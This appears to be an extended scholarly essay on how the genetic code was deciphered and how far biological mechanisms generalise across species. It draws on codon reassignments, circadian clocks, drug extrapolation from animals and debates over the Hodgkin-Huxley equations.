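The adaptor explained how a codon could specify an amino acid, but nobody knew which codon specified which amino acid. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the US National Institutes of Health, developed a way to find out using an extract of *E. coli*. The extract contained its own DNA and messenger RNA, and the protein made from them would have hidden the effect of any RNA they added. So they destroyed the DNA with an enzyme, let the extract run until its messenger RNA was used up and protein synthesis had almost stopped, and then added RNA of their choice.

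In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon Naturally Occurring or Synthetic Polyribonucleotides*, Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) report that adding poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is uracil, to a cell extract raised the uptake of radioactive phenylalanine from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute per milligram of protein. RNA made only of A or only of C had no such effect, and poly-U barely changed the uptake of 17 other amino acids. The product also behaved like a chain of pure phenylalanine, which almost no solvent dissolves. So some number of Us in a row coded for phenylalanine, although the experiment did not show how many.

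In the same year, Crick, Brenner and their colleagues used genetics to work out how many bases a codon has. They studied mutations that add or remove a base in a gene of a virus that infects bacteria. If a ribosome reads a message in fixed groups from a starting point, an extra base shifts every group after it and ruins the protein. If the groups have three bases, a second extra base doesn't help, but a third brings the reading back into step, so only the short stretch between the mutations is wrong. Suitable sets of three restored some activity. *On the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1963) added that six extra bases also worked, while four or five did not. These results pointed to codons of three bases, although they could not quite exclude six or nine.

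Nirenberg's group and Severo Ochoa's in New York next used RNA with two or more bases in random order to find the composition of about 50 codons. Suppose an RNA has five Us for every G. The chance that any three bases in a row are UUU is (5/6)³, or about 0.58. The chance of any one particular triplet with two Us and one G is (5/6)² × 1/6, or about 0.12. If an amino acid enters protein about a fifth as often as phenylalanine does, its codon probably has two Us and one G.

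The method can't give the order of the bases, because GUU, UGU and UUG, which stand for valine, cysteine and leucine, are equally common in such a mixture. *The genetic code* (Nirenberg, 1968) explains how Nirenberg and Philip Leder solved this problem. They found that an RNA only three bases long makes a ribosome bind the matching transfer RNA. They poured the reaction mixture through a filter that traps ribosomes and anything bound to them, while loose transfer RNA washes through. The filter kept transfer RNA carrying lysine when they used the triplet AAA, but none beyond the background amount when they used the pair AA, which was direct biochemical evidence for codons of three bases. The base orders found this way agreed with 43 of the 50 earlier compositions. Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory made all 64 triplets chemically, as well as longer RNAs with repeating sequences that gave an independent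 check.

### Changing the amino acid on its carrier

If Crick was right, the ribosome should respond to the anticodon and not to the amino acid. Chapeville, Lipmann and colleagues (1962), in *On the Role of Soluble Ribonucleic Acid in Coding for Amino Acids*, tested this by changing the amino acid after an enzyme had loaded it onto its transfer RNA. Cysteine differs from alanine by a single sulphur atom, so they removed the sulphur from the loaded cysteine with a nickel catalyst, which left alanine on the transfer RNA for cysteine. Then they put this hybrid into an *E. coli* extract with an artificial RNA made of U and G. The extract built the alanine into protein, even though that RNA contains codons for cysteine but none for alanine, since every alanine codon includes a C.

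The first test used an artificial message and made a meaningless product, which left some room for doubt, so Günter von Ehrenstein, Bernard Weisblum and Seymour Benzer repeated it in 1963 with a natural protein. In a cell-free system making haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, the altered carrier put alanine where haemoglobin normally has cysteine. The result also showed that the loading step is the mechanism's weak point. The ribosome will usually accept a wrong amino acid once an enzyme has loaded it, so the accuracy of the code depends heavily on that step, and a change there could change the code itself.

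### Mixing parts from different species

Benzer and Weisblum had already considered that the code might have diverged between lineages, because the genes for loading enzymes and transfer RNAs can mutate. In *On the Species Specificity of Acceptor RNA and Attachment Enzymes* (1961), they combined enzymes from one organism with transfer RNA from another and found that the outcome depended on both the organisms and the amino acid. Earlier experiments with leucine had also given mixed results. The yeast and *E. coli* enzymes each loaded only their own species' transfer RNA, but the enzymes and transfer RNAs of rat liver and *E. coli* were interchangeable.

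A failure of this kind means only that an enzyme does not recognize a foreign transfer RNA. The two species may still have the same code, with both using UUG for leucine. The later steps turned out to be more tolerant of parts from other species. In Nirenberg and Matthaei's extract, RNA from yeast raised the uptake of valine about tenfold and RNA from tobacco mosaic virus about twentyfold. That proved only that a bacterial extract could make some sort of protein from foreign RNA. In 1961, von Ehrenstein and Fritz Lipmann combined parts from immature rabbit red blood cells with parts from *E. coli* and obtained something very like rabbit haemoglobin. Crick thought this result would be unlikely if the two species had very different codes. In his Nobel lecture in December 1962, he still listed the universality of the code as "not yet known".

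Nirenberg, Caskey and colleagues (1966), in *The RNA Code and Protein Synthesis*, described a direct test of whether different species translate codons the same way. They took transfer RNA from *E. coli*, from the liver of the toad *Xenopus* and from guinea pig liver. They loaded each kind with amino acids using enzymes from the same species, which avoided the problem of foreign enzymes. They then tested the triplets one by one, always on *E. coli* ribosomes. The full comparison, which Richard Marshall, Thomas Caskey and Nirenberg published in 1967, covered 50 codons and found almost identical translations in the three species.

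The strength of the response varied much more. AAG for lysine barely worked with *E. coli* transfer RNA but worked very well with transfer RNA from the two animals. AGG for arginine and AUA for isoleucine showed the same pattern, while GCG for alanine and UCG for serine worked best with *E. coli* transfer RNA. Toad muscle and toad liver did not differ for the four amino acids the group compared, so the variation seemed to be between species rather than tissues.

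A separate comparison of alanine in yeast and *E. coli* helps to explain the pattern. The table gives the share of the available alanine-carrying transfer RNA that each codon bound to ribosomes when that RNA was scarce:

| Codon | Yeast | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| GCU | 59% | 18% |
| GCC | 45% | 2% |
| GCA | 45% | 38% |
| GCG | 3% | 64% |

Chemists knew the complete sequence of this yeast transfer RNA. Its probable anticodon contained inosine, a modified base, in the position that pairs with the codon's third base. Crick had just proposed that pairing at this position is loose, or "wobbles", and that inosine there can pair with U, C or A but not G. The yeast column matches his proposal. All four codons mean alanine in both species, but the species read them with different sets of transfer RNAs. Genetic engineers still have to allow for such differences. A human gene full of AGG codons may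 work poorly in *E. coli*, which has little transfer RNA for them, until engineers replace them with other arginine codons.

The binding test also had limits. Some triplets that cells translate normally bound weakly, such as AAG in *E. coli*. UGA bound guinea pig transfer RNA carrying cysteine, although it is a stop codon in the standard code. Because every test used *E. coli* ribosomes and isolated triplets, the tests examined the transfer RNAs and their enzymes but not how ribosomes find the start of a message. The sample was also small, with one bacterium, two vertebrates and some results from yeast. Nirenberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that most, if not all, life on Earth uses almost the same code. Later work has supported this conclusion and found small variations in the code.

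### Exceptions to the code

Crick's "central dogma" of molecular biology, stated in 1958, is that once information about sequence has passed into protein, it cannot get out again. People often describe viruses that add or leave out a step between DNA and protein as breaking the dogma, but Takeuchi and Kaneko (2025), in *Generalising the Central Dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology*, point out that this confuses Crick's claim with the textbook formula DNA → RNA → protein. Copying RNA back into DNA is consistent with Crick's claim, and so are prions, misfolded proteins that pass on their shape but not their sequence. The exceptions below are also consistent with it, because they concern the meanings of particular codons or the way translation begins.

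The first known exception to the genetic code was found in human mitochondria, which have a small set of genes and make a few proteins on their own ribosomes with their own transfer RNAs. In 1979 Bart Barrell, Alan Bankier and Jacques Drouin, in Cambridge, compared the base sequence of one human mitochondrial gene with the amino acid sequence of the corresponding protein from cattle. Where the protein had tryptophan, the gene often had UGA, which ends the chain in the standard code. The comparison also suggested that AUA coded for methionine instead of isoleucine.

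Later work found that AGA and AGG do not mean arginine in human mitochondria, so four of the 64 codons differ from the standard table. The other 60 keep their meanings, and the mitochondrion still transcribes its genes and reads the messengers in triplets with transfer RNAs. Crick's "frozen accident" explanation holds that the code stopped changing because a new meaning for a codon would alter every protein whose gene contains it, damaging too many proteins at once. That explanation applies much less to human mitochondria, which make only 13 proteins.

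Biologists found more exceptions in the following decades, mostly by chance. Several single-celled ciliates read UAA and UAG as glutamine, and the bacterium *Mycoplasma* reads UGA as tryptophan. Chance discoveries give little idea of how common exceptions are. Shulgina and Eddy (2021) searched systematically in *A computational screen for alternative genetic codes in over 250,000 genomes*. Their program, Codetta, predicts what each codon means from the genome alone. It aligns an organism's genes with families of known proteins and checks which amino acid those proteins usually have where the codon appears. If AGG usually appears where related proteins have methionine, it probably means methionine in that organism.

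Among more than 250,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea (a separate branch of single-celled organisms without a nucleus), the screen found five new changes, all to arginine codons. They were the first known cases in bacteria of a codon switching from one amino acid to another, as earlier bacterial cases had involved stop codons. In one group of uncultivated bacteria, AGG has become the main codon for methionine, probably because an arginine transfer RNA began to carry methionine. Benzer and Weisblum had imagined this kind of change at the loading step. CGA and CGG changed their meaning in genomes with few Gs and Cs, where mutation had probably made these codons rare, so the change damaged few proteins.

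Five changes is a small number for 250,000 genomes, but those genomes represent far fewer independent lineages because databases hold many near-identical genomes of the same well-studied bacteria. The predictions also rest mainly on sequence comparison, and most still need to be confirmed in the proteins. Even so, a screen of this size would probably have found radically different codes if they were common in the groups it covered. Each of the five changes affects only one or two codons.

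### Different ways to start

Bacteria and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) differ more in how they begin translation than in what their codons mean. In *E. coli*, the first amino acid is methionine with a formyl group attached. A special transfer RNA brings it to the start codon, usually AUG and less often GUG, while a different transfer RNA supplies methionine for later AUG codons. The small ribosomal subunit finds the start codon partly by pairing with a short sequence just before it, so one bacterial messenger RNA can carry several genes, each with its own start codon.

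In eukaryotes, the smaller part of the ribosome usually attaches to a chemical cap at the front end of the messenger and moves along until it meets a suitable AUG, most often the first. The initial methionine has no formyl group, and many more proteins help than in bacteria. The ribosomes also differ in size. As Rheinberger recounts, by about 1960 researchers had found that bacterial ribosomes settle more slowly in a centrifuge than those from animals or yeast, although both kinds split into a large and a small piece.

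The early experiments did not reveal this difference partly because they could bypass the normal start. Poly-U contains no start codon, but Nirenberg and colleagues noted that ribosomes in an *E. coli* extract with somewhat more magnesium will begin on such RNA without formyl-methionine. Researchers could therefore work out the code before anyone understood initiation, but a successful mixed-species experiment gave little evidence about whether one species could start translating another's messages.

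*E. coli* often makes little or no protein from an unmodified human gene because the messenger RNA lacks a bacterial starting signal. In 1978 researchers got *E. coli* to make the two chains of human insulin by attaching synthetic insulin genes to one of the bacterium's own genes. Once translation had begun, the bacterial ribosomes read the insulin codons correctly. A schema of translation that covers both bacteria and eukaryotes therefore has to leave out how the ribosome finds its starting place.

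### Bacteria with altered codes

Engineers have also made exceptions deliberately. In 2019 Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge replaced the genome of *E. coli* with a synthetic one that used only 61 codons, omitting two serine codons and the stop codon UAG. Two years later the group removed the transfer RNAs and the release protein that had read the three missing codons, and the bacteria became resistant to a range of viruses. A virus relies on its host's machinery to translate its genes, and these cells could no longer read every codon in those genes. George Church's laboratory and its collaborators later found that some other viruses can overcome this defence by bringing their own transfer RNAs.

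In February 2025 Farren Isaacs's laboratory at Yale and its collaborators reported a strain called Ochre, in which UAA is the only stop codon. They began with *E. coli* that already lacked UAG and changed the ending of 1,195 genes from UGA to UAA. They also altered the release protein and the tryptophan transfer RNA so that neither would respond much to UGA. That freed UAG and UGA to encode two amino acids not found in ordinary proteins, and the cells could put both into one protein with more than 99% accuracy. To load the new amino acids, the group used enzymes and transfer RNAs derived from other microbes, which mostly do not interact with *E. coli*'s own enzymes and transfer RNAs. This kind of engineering depends on the same poor exchange between species that had complicated the mixing experiments of 1961.

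Later in 2025 Chin's laboratory described Syn57, an *E. coli* strain whose synthetic genome, made with more than 100,000 changes, does not use seven codons: four for serine, two for alanine and the stop codon UAG. Syn57 grows much more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*, but it is alive, so a cell does not need all 64 codons. The remaining 57 codons keep their standard meanings.

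## Shared descent as a reason to extend a mechanism

The usual explanation for the near-universal genetic code is that living things inherited it from a common ancestor. Biologists also use this reasoning to predict that a mechanism found in one organism will probably turn up in its relatives, which would have inherited it from the same ancestor.

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, divide the inference into two steps. Biologists find a trait in several related species and infer that their common ancestor had it. They then infer that another descendant of that ancestor has kept it. For example, nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives deep in Antarctic waters. In 2010, Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from smaller squid of the same family, allowing for body size. Their estimate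 was so low that the colossal squid probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it.

Inference from shared descent gets weaker the longer ago the common ancestor lived and the more easily the trait changes. A bacterium's ancestry is also a less reliable guide to its enzymes, because bacteria can pick up genes from distantly related species.

### Why some mechanisms change slowly

Descendants diverge, so the inference also needs a reason to think the mechanism has hardly changed. Crick (1968), in *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, gave such a reason for the code. He compared two explanations of why other organisms seemed to use the same codon table as *E. coli*. In the stereochemical theory, each amino acid physically fits its codon or anticodon, so the code could not be different. In the "frozen accident" theory, the pairings arose largely by chance and stay fixed because a change would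 now damage too many proteins at once.

Freezing explains why the code stays the same within a lineage, but it would preserve different codes in different lineages just as well. To explain why all organisms have the same code, Crick also had to assume that all life descends from a single interbreeding population.

Crick suggested how the code could have changed before it froze. Early cells probably made a few crude proteins from a few amino acids. A new amino acid could take over some of an older one's codons if it helped at least one protein more than it harmed the others, which was most likely when the two amino acids were chemically alike. This would give similar amino acids similar codons, and in the present code every codon with U in the middle stands for an oily amino acid. As cells came to make more, and more refined, proteins, adding another amino acid would have disrupted too many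 of them.

There was already some evidence against the stereochemical theory. A mutant *E. coli* transfer RNA for tyrosine had a changed anticodon but still accepted tyrosine, so the loading enzyme did not need the original anticodon. But Crick thought his own theory had the major defect of being "too accommodating", since it could loosely explain anything. The theory is easier to test now. If the code froze because proteins depended on it, the codons that few proteins depend on should change most often, and many of the known reassignments, such as those in mitochondria, fit that prediction.

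In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, Wimsatt generalizes Crick's idea as "generative entrenchment", meaning that a part becomes harder to change as more things depend on it. For example, a manufacturer could easily cut a non-standard screw thread, but it would not fit anyone else's nuts and bolts.

Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, measure entrenchment by drawing an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part to the parts it affects. A part's entrenchment is the number of other parts that can be reached from it by following the arrows. In their simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with this number. For example, if a change has a 90% chance of leaving each dependent part unharmed, independently of the rest, the chance that it harms none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with ten dependent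 parts and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, with fifty.

Wimsatt and Schank also adapted a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Each of Kauffman's 100 simulated organisms had 20 genes joined by 20 connections. Mutation rewired the connections at random, while selection favoured the original wiring. Kauffman made every connection equally valuable, and after 1,000 generations random ones had replaced about 45% of the originals. Wimsatt and Schank made a connection more valuable if more genes lay downstream of it. About half the connections still disappeared, but nearly all of those had few genes downstream. This partly follows from how they set up the model. It is more informative that small differences in value were enough to produce the effect.

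Early development varies a good deal among amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins, although entrenchment seems to predict that the earliest stages of an embryo should vary least between species, since everything later depends on them. Wimsatt and Schank think the mismatch may arise because their models leave out duplicate genes and other backups. If a cell has two copies of a gene, one can change while the other keeps doing the original job.

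### The daily clock in flies and mice

Conservation is usually incomplete, and *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2009) shows how biologists worked with a partial match. Its example is the internal clock that gives animals a rhythm of about 24 hours even in constant darkness. Fruit flies, for instance, emerge from their pupae around dawn, and they emerge at the same hour when kept in the dark. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer produced mutant flies whose daily rhythm was shorter than normal, longer than normal or absent. All three mutations were in one gene, which they named *period*, or *per*.

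In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash found that the gene's messenger RNA rises and falls each day, and that its protein, PER, follows about eight hours later. They proposed a feedback loop in which PER builds up, enters the nucleus and shuts off its own gene. PER production then stops, the existing PER breaks down, and the gene turns back on. But PER cannot bind to DNA, and nobody knew what delayed its entry into the nucleus. In 1994 Michael Young's laboratory found a second gene, *timeless*, whose protein, TIM, has to pair with PER before the two can enter the nucleus.

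Researchers identified the protein that switches *per* on through work on mice. In 1994 Joseph Takahashi's laboratory reported a mouse mutant with long daily cycles, and three years later it identified the mutated gene, *Clock*. The gene codes for the kind of DNA-binding protein that the fly researchers were looking for. In 1998 Takahashi's group and others showed that CLOCK works with a partner, BMAL1, and that the mouse pair binds to the control region of the fly's *per* gene. Fly researchers looked for counterparts of both proteins and soon found them.

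Meanwhile, other groups had found *per* in mice and humans. The mouse protein is about 44% identical to the fly's, and mammals have three versions of the gene. Deleting one of the three does not stop the clock, but deleting both *Per1* and *Per2* does.

At this point, the clock looked like the same mechanism with some extra copies, except that *timeless* did not fit. Mice have a similar gene, but its protein level does not cycle in constant conditions, and light raises that level, whereas light lowers TIM in flies.

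Cryptochrome (CRY) also has different roles in flies and mammals. It is related to a blue-light sensor in plants, and in flies it resets the clock by lowering TIM levels when light reaches it. Researchers expected it to do the same in mice, and the first results supported this. The retina contained CRY, and mice without CRY2, one of the two mouse versions, did not adjust properly to light. But these mice also had longer daily cycles in total darkness, where a light sensor should make no difference. In 1999 another group showed that mice lacking both versions have no rhythm in the dark. The same year, experiments in cultured cells showed that both versions block CLOCK and BMAL1. In mammals, then, CRY has TIM's role as PER's partner in the feedback loop.

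The researchers therefore still had to find out what resets the mammalian clock. In 1998 Ignacio Provencio and colleagues had found a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, in frog skin cells, and two years later they found it in the inner retina of mammals. Jens Hannibal then located it in the nerve cells that run from the eye to the brain's clock. Mice without melanopsin adjust their clocks to light less well, and mice that also lack working rods and cones, the eye's other light sensors, do not adjust them at all.

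| Job in the clock | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the clock genes on | Counterparts of CLOCK and BMAL1 | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Switching them off | PER with TIM | PER with CRY |
| Resetting the clock by light | CRY | Mainly melanopsin, with help from rods and cones |

Bechtel concludes from this history that when a conserved protein turns out to do a new job, researchers should ask what does its old job now and what happened to the protein that used to do its new job. The first question led to melanopsin, and the second led, with less success, back to the mammalian *timeless* gene. Deleting that gene kills mouse embryos. In 2003 researchers suppressed it in slices of brain tissue and the rhythm stopped, but Bechtel still considered its role undecided in 2009. It may also not be the true counterpart of fly *timeless*, because it more closely resembles a second fly gene, *timeout*.

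Bechtel describes CRY as having replaced TIM, but TIM may have replaced CRY instead. Comparing two species can show that they differ but not which of them changed. In 2005 Steven Reppert's laboratory reported that monarch butterflies have two cryptochromes, one that senses light, like the fly's, and one that shuts off clock genes, like the mouse's. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of insects and mammals had both kinds and that fruit flies lost the second, which would make the fruit fly the unusual one.

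### Judging similarity without knowing the target

The clock researchers could test their expectations directly in mice, but medical researchers often use animals to predict what a drug will do to people before anyone takes it. To know that an animal is similar enough to humans, however, they seem to need to know the human mechanism already, in which case they hardly need the animal. The abstract of *Models and mechanisms* lists this as one of two problems that any account of extrapolation must solve. The other is how extrapolation can work when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the outcome.

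Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, show the difficulty. As *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts, Akira Endo's group in Japan tested the first statin on rats in the 1970s and found almost no effect on blood cholesterol. The drug blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol, but rat livers compensate by making more of the enzyme. The drug did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Endo's group learned that the rat was a poor model only by investigating the mechanism.

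The philosopher Daniel Steel replies with a method he calls comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare the two species only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. If the early stages of a mechanism affect the outcome only through one later stage, researchers can compare just that stage and the ones after it. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on crops, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive form and then neutralizes it, and mice neutralize it much faster than rats do. Researchers can study this stage in human liver tissue without giving anyone aflatoxin, and humans turn out to be closer to rats.

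I think Steel's reply escapes the circle, because measuring one or two stages takes far less knowledge than understanding the whole mechanism. Researchers still need to know where differences are likely, which they often learn from related species. The comparison also works only if no other route to the outcome bypasses the stages they compare.

A drug trial in 2006 failed for the second reason. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of CD28 outside the cell is identical in humans and the monkeys used in testing. Six volunteers received a five-hundredth of the highest dose that had caused no harm in the monkeys, and all six became severely ill as their immune systems released large amounts of signalling molecules. Later work suggested that the immune cells responsible carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys, a difference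 that the comparison of the receptors had missed.

Shared descent is therefore better evidence that a part is present than that an intervention will have the same overall effect. Yeast, for instance, has versions of the enzyme that statins block, in a similar pathway that makes ergosterol instead of cholesterol. Researchers have used yeast to study how statins affect cells, but it cannot show whether a drug prevents heart disease. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* also recommends testing very different species, because a result they all share is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

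### Specimens or representations

Philosophers disagree about what a laboratory organism represents. Levy and Currie contrast it with a theoretical model, such as the equations Vito Volterra published in 1926 for populations of predators and prey. Volterra chose what to put into his model and then argued that the Adriatic fisheries resembled it in the respects that mattered. Biologists take the fruit fly from a wild population rather than designing it to resemble its targets, and they treat it as a specimen of a larger class even after breeding and standardizing it. They may think it typical because of shared descent, or because of what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence, meaning rough similarities across the class. Levy and Currie say Hodgkin and Huxley relied on circumstantial evidence when they suggested that other tissues conduct as the squid axon does, because the suggestion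 rested on the similar effects of sodium and potassium.

Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms*, treat an organism as a representation of some phenomenon in some range of species. A research community has to accept the reasons for connecting the organism to what it represents. They think accounts based on ancestry are too narrow because such accounts do not explain why a community accepts an organism when it does. For example, few botanists worked on thale cress (*Arabidopsis*), a small weed, because it had no value to farmers and resisted the chemicals that geneticists used to cause mutations. In 1986 a method of inserting genes with a bacterium made mutants easy to produce, and funding and a large research community followed, although the plant's ancestry had not changed.

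Ankeny and Leonelli explain well how biologists choose organisms, but they say little about whether the results hold in other organisms. They accept that a community can find an organism plausible before it has much evidence, and give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose early supporters knew little about how closely its genes matched those of other animals. Levy and Currie are more useful on that question because they treat the choice of organism as a sampling problem. They cite the biologists Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff, who warned that species chosen for convenience tend to lack common features such as complex life cycles.

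The squid is a sample of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) discusses it as a "Krogh organism", one that researchers choose because an unusual feature makes a particular problem easy to study. According to the entry, such organisms usually do not support generalizations the way model organisms can. The squid's mechanism did turn out to apply widely, but physiologists established this through new measurements in other animals.

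### Chemistry as a rival explanation

Two organisms can also have the same mechanism because few chemical arrangements would work, so unrelated lineages may evolve the same one independently. Such a constraint is a reason to expect the mechanism wherever organisms face the same problem, whereas shared descent is a reason to expect it only among relatives.

The Krebs cycle is a plausible case. The bond between an acetyl group's two carbon atoms is hard to break directly, but joining the group to oxaloacetate makes a larger molecule that enzymes can rearrange and cut. Chemistry also limits individual steps. *Rethinking glycolysis* (Bar-Even et al., 2012) points out that the cycle could not turn succinate into malate by passing hydrogen to NAD⁺, its usual carrier, without an input of energy. It passes the hydrogen to ubiquinone, which accepts it more readily.

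Meléndez-Hevia, Waddell and Cascante (1996), in *The puzzle of the Krebs citric acid cycle*, analysed the cycle as a chemical design problem, with the goal of oxidizing acetate and supplying hydrogen for making ATP. They found that several routes were chemically possible, but the one in living cells has the fewest steps and yields the most ATP. They also concluded that it was the only one of these routes that cells could have built from the reactions they already had.

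The study is sometimes useful to people who want to explain the Krebs cycle by chemistry alone, but its conclusion also depends on history. Chemistry explains why natural selection would keep the cycle once cells had it. To explain how cells came to have it, Meléndez-Hevia and colleagues appeal to reactions that already existed, which earlier work had traced to amino acid synthesis. The best design for releasing energy may not be the best for making building materials, which may be why so many microbes have only part of the cycle or run it differently.

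Features that chemistry leaves open can help separate the two explanations. Many different amino acid sequences can fold into enzymes that do the same job, so a close match between two long sequences is strong evidence of descent, as it is for ion channels. If two organisms carry out the same step with unrelated enzymes, they probably acquired the ability separately. The codon table is also good evidence of descent if its pairings were largely accidental, because two lineages would be very unlikely to arrive at the same table by chance. If the stereochemical theory were right, a shared table would be much weaker evidence of common ancestry.

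### Whether descent came first

For the four mechanisms in this report, scientists mostly used shared descent to explain similarities they had already found. Krebs mentioned common descent at the end of his Nobel lecture, after describing years of tests on different tissues and organisms. Hodgkin and Huxley relied on the similar effects of ions instead. Benzer and Weisblum considered evolution in 1961, but as a reason to suspect that the code had diverged.

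Crick (1963) wrote that the same 20 amino acids and four bases occur throughout nature, with minor reservations, and called this one of biochemistry's more striking generalizations. He presented it as an observation, not as a deduction from shared ancestry. In 1968 he still considered the claim that all organisms have an identical code "very far from being proved". By then Nirenberg's group had published its comparison of three species, and Crick explained the similarity by common ancestry.

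This evidence is limited because researchers justify their conclusions in scientific papers but seldom explain why they thought an experiment was worth trying. Biochemists who looked for the Krebs cycle in one animal after finding it in another may have taken the animals' kinship for granted. But before the 1980s, kinship gave them little practical help, because they could not tell from shared ancestry which protein to look for.

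Gene sequences made shared descent much more useful for prediction. Once biologists had a gene from one species, they could search for its counterpart in another, as they did with the release proteins of yeast and nerve cells. The clock researchers searched in both directions, from fly to mouse for *per* and from mouse to fly for *Clock*. They also relied on descent when they assumed that cryptochrome was a light sensor in mice, but experiments in total darkness showed that they were wrong.

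## What equations and linking experiments added

Shared descent gave biologists a reason to look for a mechanism in other organisms. To find out whether it was there and in what form, they needed measurements and experiments that linked one system to another. The four schemas relied on these to very different degrees.

| Schema | First preparation | Quantitative element | Linking experiment | What carried over | Limits found |
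|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs cycle | Minced pigeon breast muscle | Extra oxygen per molecule of added citrate; one pyruvate per fumarate in poisoned muscle | An enzyme from pig heart made citrate from yeast's acetyl coenzyme A | The reactions and, in many respiring cells, the loop | Many microbes run only part of the loop, or run it backwards |
| Action potential | Squid giant axon | Equations fitted to voltage-clamp records | Frog eggs given RNA for rat sodium channels produced sodium currents | The form of the equations and the way of measuring | Constants differ between tissues; some spikes use calcium or chloride |
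| Synaptic transmission | Frog muscle | The Poisson rule for numbers of quanta | A yeast protein replaced NSF in a mammalian mixture | Release in quanta; the fusion proteins | Electrical synapses; the rule fails when release is likely |
| Protein synthesis | Extracts of rat liver and *E. coli* | Length and composition of codons, from counts and probabilities | Toad and guinea pig transfer RNA matched codons on *E. coli* ribosomes | The codon table and the adaptors | A few reassigned codons; different ways to start |

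A schema's scope does not correspond to the amount of mathematics behind it. Protein synthesis has the widest scope of the four, and its discoverers needed little more than counting and multiplying probabilities. The action potential has by far the most elaborate equations, and Hodgkin and Huxley applied them only to the squid.

### Whether the squid equations explained the spike

Philosophers disagree about whether the 1952 equations explained the action potential or only described it accurately. The dispute matters for generality because an accurate description of a squid axon is not in itself a reason to expect that description to fit a rabbit axon.

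In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver compares the equations with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. The variables n, m and h give the right conductance at each moment, but the neuroscientist Michael Mauk pointed out that a lookup table would have done that too. Craver allows that Hodgkin and Huxley had a partial explanation, since they knew that ions cross the membrane and what drives them. He thinks the full explanation came only with the channels, but many biophysicists distrusted the idea of channels for years. Bertil Hille, one of the first to work on them, recalled that at meetings between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

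If Craver is right, we need to know about channels to justify extending the squid results, because only the mechanism shows when the relations in the equations would change or fail. The shared ancestry of the channel genes does justify extending them, and Schaffner, in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Systems Biology*, quotes Hille's remark that many findings about one type of channel apply to the others. But physiologists had extended the equations to toad nerve and heart muscle about twenty years before anyone sequenced a channel gene, so they must have had another reason or simply wanted to see whether it would work.

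Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's model was explanatory even though they fitted part of it to data and made false assumptions about the particles. Its generalizations are invariant, and it is modular, meaning that an experimenter can change one relation without disturbing the others. For instance, changing the sodium concentration outside an axon shifts sodium's equilibrium potential but not potassium's. Weber also holds that such explanations get their force from physics and chemistry.

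Physical laws do carry over from one cell to another without new experiments. The Nernst equation gives an ion's equilibrium potential from its concentrations inside and outside the cell:

V = (RT/zF) ln(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside)

Here R and F are physical constants, T is the absolute temperature and z is the ion's charge. For sodium, a tenfold concentration ratio gives about 56 mV in a squid axon at 8 °C and 62 mV in a human one at 37 °C. But the same equation holds in a red blood cell, which never fires. A cell is excitable because of the way its conductances change with voltage, and Weber concedes that this part of the model came from curve fitting. His argument therefore gives the widest scope to the part of the model that does least to distinguish excitable cells from others. Schaffner is more cautious about the laws. He calls them constraints and foundations, but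 doesn't think the equations could be derived from them alone.

In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy distinguishes how a single gate opens, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain, from how the states of many gates add up to a spike. Levy thinks the equations explain the second with a minimal picture in which each gate is either open or closed, lets through one kind of ion, and acts independently of the rest. Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had ruled out one kind of carrier, and they knew that warming the axon speeds up the conductance changes but leaves their maximum the same, as one would expect if the number of gates is fixed. Sigworth and Neher later confirmed the picture with recordings that did not require knowing what a channel looks like.

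The addition works because random variation averages out. If a patch of membrane has N independent gates, each open with probability p, the open fraction typically varies around p by this proportion:

√((1 − p) / (pN))

With p at one half, the variation is 10% for 100 gates, 1% for 10,000 and 0.1% for a million. Levy's account therefore gives a reason for wide scope that doesn't depend on shared ancestry, because any membrane with many independent gates will behave smoothly, whatever the gates are made of. It also implies that this smoothness breaks down where gates are few. In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated that in axons thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, single sodium channels opening at random would trigger spikes that no input had caused.

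Craver's comparison with Ptolemy has another weakness. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that Hodgkin and Huxley estimated the parameters of a system they had already hypothesized, rather than fitting a stock curve to data. He points to a failed prediction. The equations treat sodium inactivation as a separate process that depends directly on voltage. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas showed that it is separate by removing it with an enzyme inside the axon while the channels could still open. But its dependence on voltage turned out to be mostly indirect. Physiologists counted this as an error in the model, which would make no sense if the equations were not a claim about the process.

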